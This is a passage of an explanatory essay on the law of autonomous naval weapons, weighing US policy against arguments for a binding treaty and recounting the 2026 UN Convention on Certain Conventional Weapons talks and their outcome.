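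A lost link mainly affects the duty to call off an attack. Operators cannot recall many ordinary missiles either, and the law requires only feasible precautions. But a missile's flight lasts minutes, whereas an unmanned vessel might remain approved to attack for hours. The commander therefore has to decide before launch what the vessel should do if it detects an unknown ship near the target.

According to paragraph 9.12 of the US Navy's 2022 Commander's Handbook, autonomy does not in itself make a weapon unlawful. This is a persuasive reading of current law, which has no general rule against weapons that select their own targets. Commanders must still show that each use is lawful. Using a vessel that reliably recognises warships might be lawful in an empty stretch of ocean but unlawful in a crowded strait.

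### The case for a binding limit

Supporters of a treaty can argue that proportionality requires a person who knows the facts at the time of the attack. Weighing the lives of a ferry's passengers against the value of sinking a frigate is a moral and military judgment, and no sensor can measure the answer. A vessel that finds and attacks targets on its own relies on a judgment someone made hours earlier about a situation that has since changed. If it kills the passengers, the commander may truthfully say that nobody could have predicted it, and the programmers may truthfully say that they never chose the target.

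National policy is a weak protection against this. One official can waive the American senior review, and the president can order a new directive in 90 days. Other governments need not have such a policy. A treaty would be harder to drop in a crisis and would apply to every country that joined. States set a precedent in 1995, when they banned blinding laser weapons before armies had come to depend on them.

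The American approach rests on the argument that existing law already forbids the attacks people fear. A rule against autonomy as such would also ban guns that protect crews from missiles too fast for a person to stop, yet it would not apply to an officer who shells a village. Human approval does not protect anyone if the operator has to rush it. Thorough testing and strict limits on time, area and targets might protect civilians better.

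Verification is the hardest problem for a treaty. A change of settings could let a boat that needed human approval for every shot one day attack without it the next, and an inspector on the pier would see no difference. If one navy complied and its opponent cheated, jamming could stop the compliant navy's vessels from firing but not the opponent's.

That objection is strong against a total ban but weaker against a narrow limit. The directive already requires attacks to stay within the time and area a commander intends. If a treaty required the same, and barred vessels from hunting for crewed targets while out of contact, the United States would give up little that its own policy clearly permits without special approval. It would lose the option of a waiver, which is much of what treaty supporters want to remove. Such a treaty would still depend on trust because states could not verify compliance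 in advance, but the same is true of much of the law of armed conflict.

### The UN talks of 2026

Governments have discussed a limit on autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

The GGE on LAWS, an expert group, spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (December 2025) provisionally described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The draft also called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. The word "control" could matter because it suggests an ability to affect the weapon after launch. A commander can exercise judgment before launching a vessel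 with no communications link, but cannot control it afterwards.

The chair told delegates at a United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down" but finds that a record number of states now support negotiating binding rules. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) questions whether the consensus on a description amounted to real agreement.

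In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol on AI weapons (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A Peruvian ambassador due to chair part of the November conference then suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

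The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker outcome than either proposal sought. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be viewed less favourably.

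Before the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) had pointed out that, if consensus failed, Article 8 of the convention would let a majority of the parties call for a conference on a new protocol. Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, as countries did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. Neither the United States nor Russia joined that ban, and several European countries have recently left it because they feel threatened by Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could meet the same difficulty, since its members would give up weapons that their most likely opponent was free to use.
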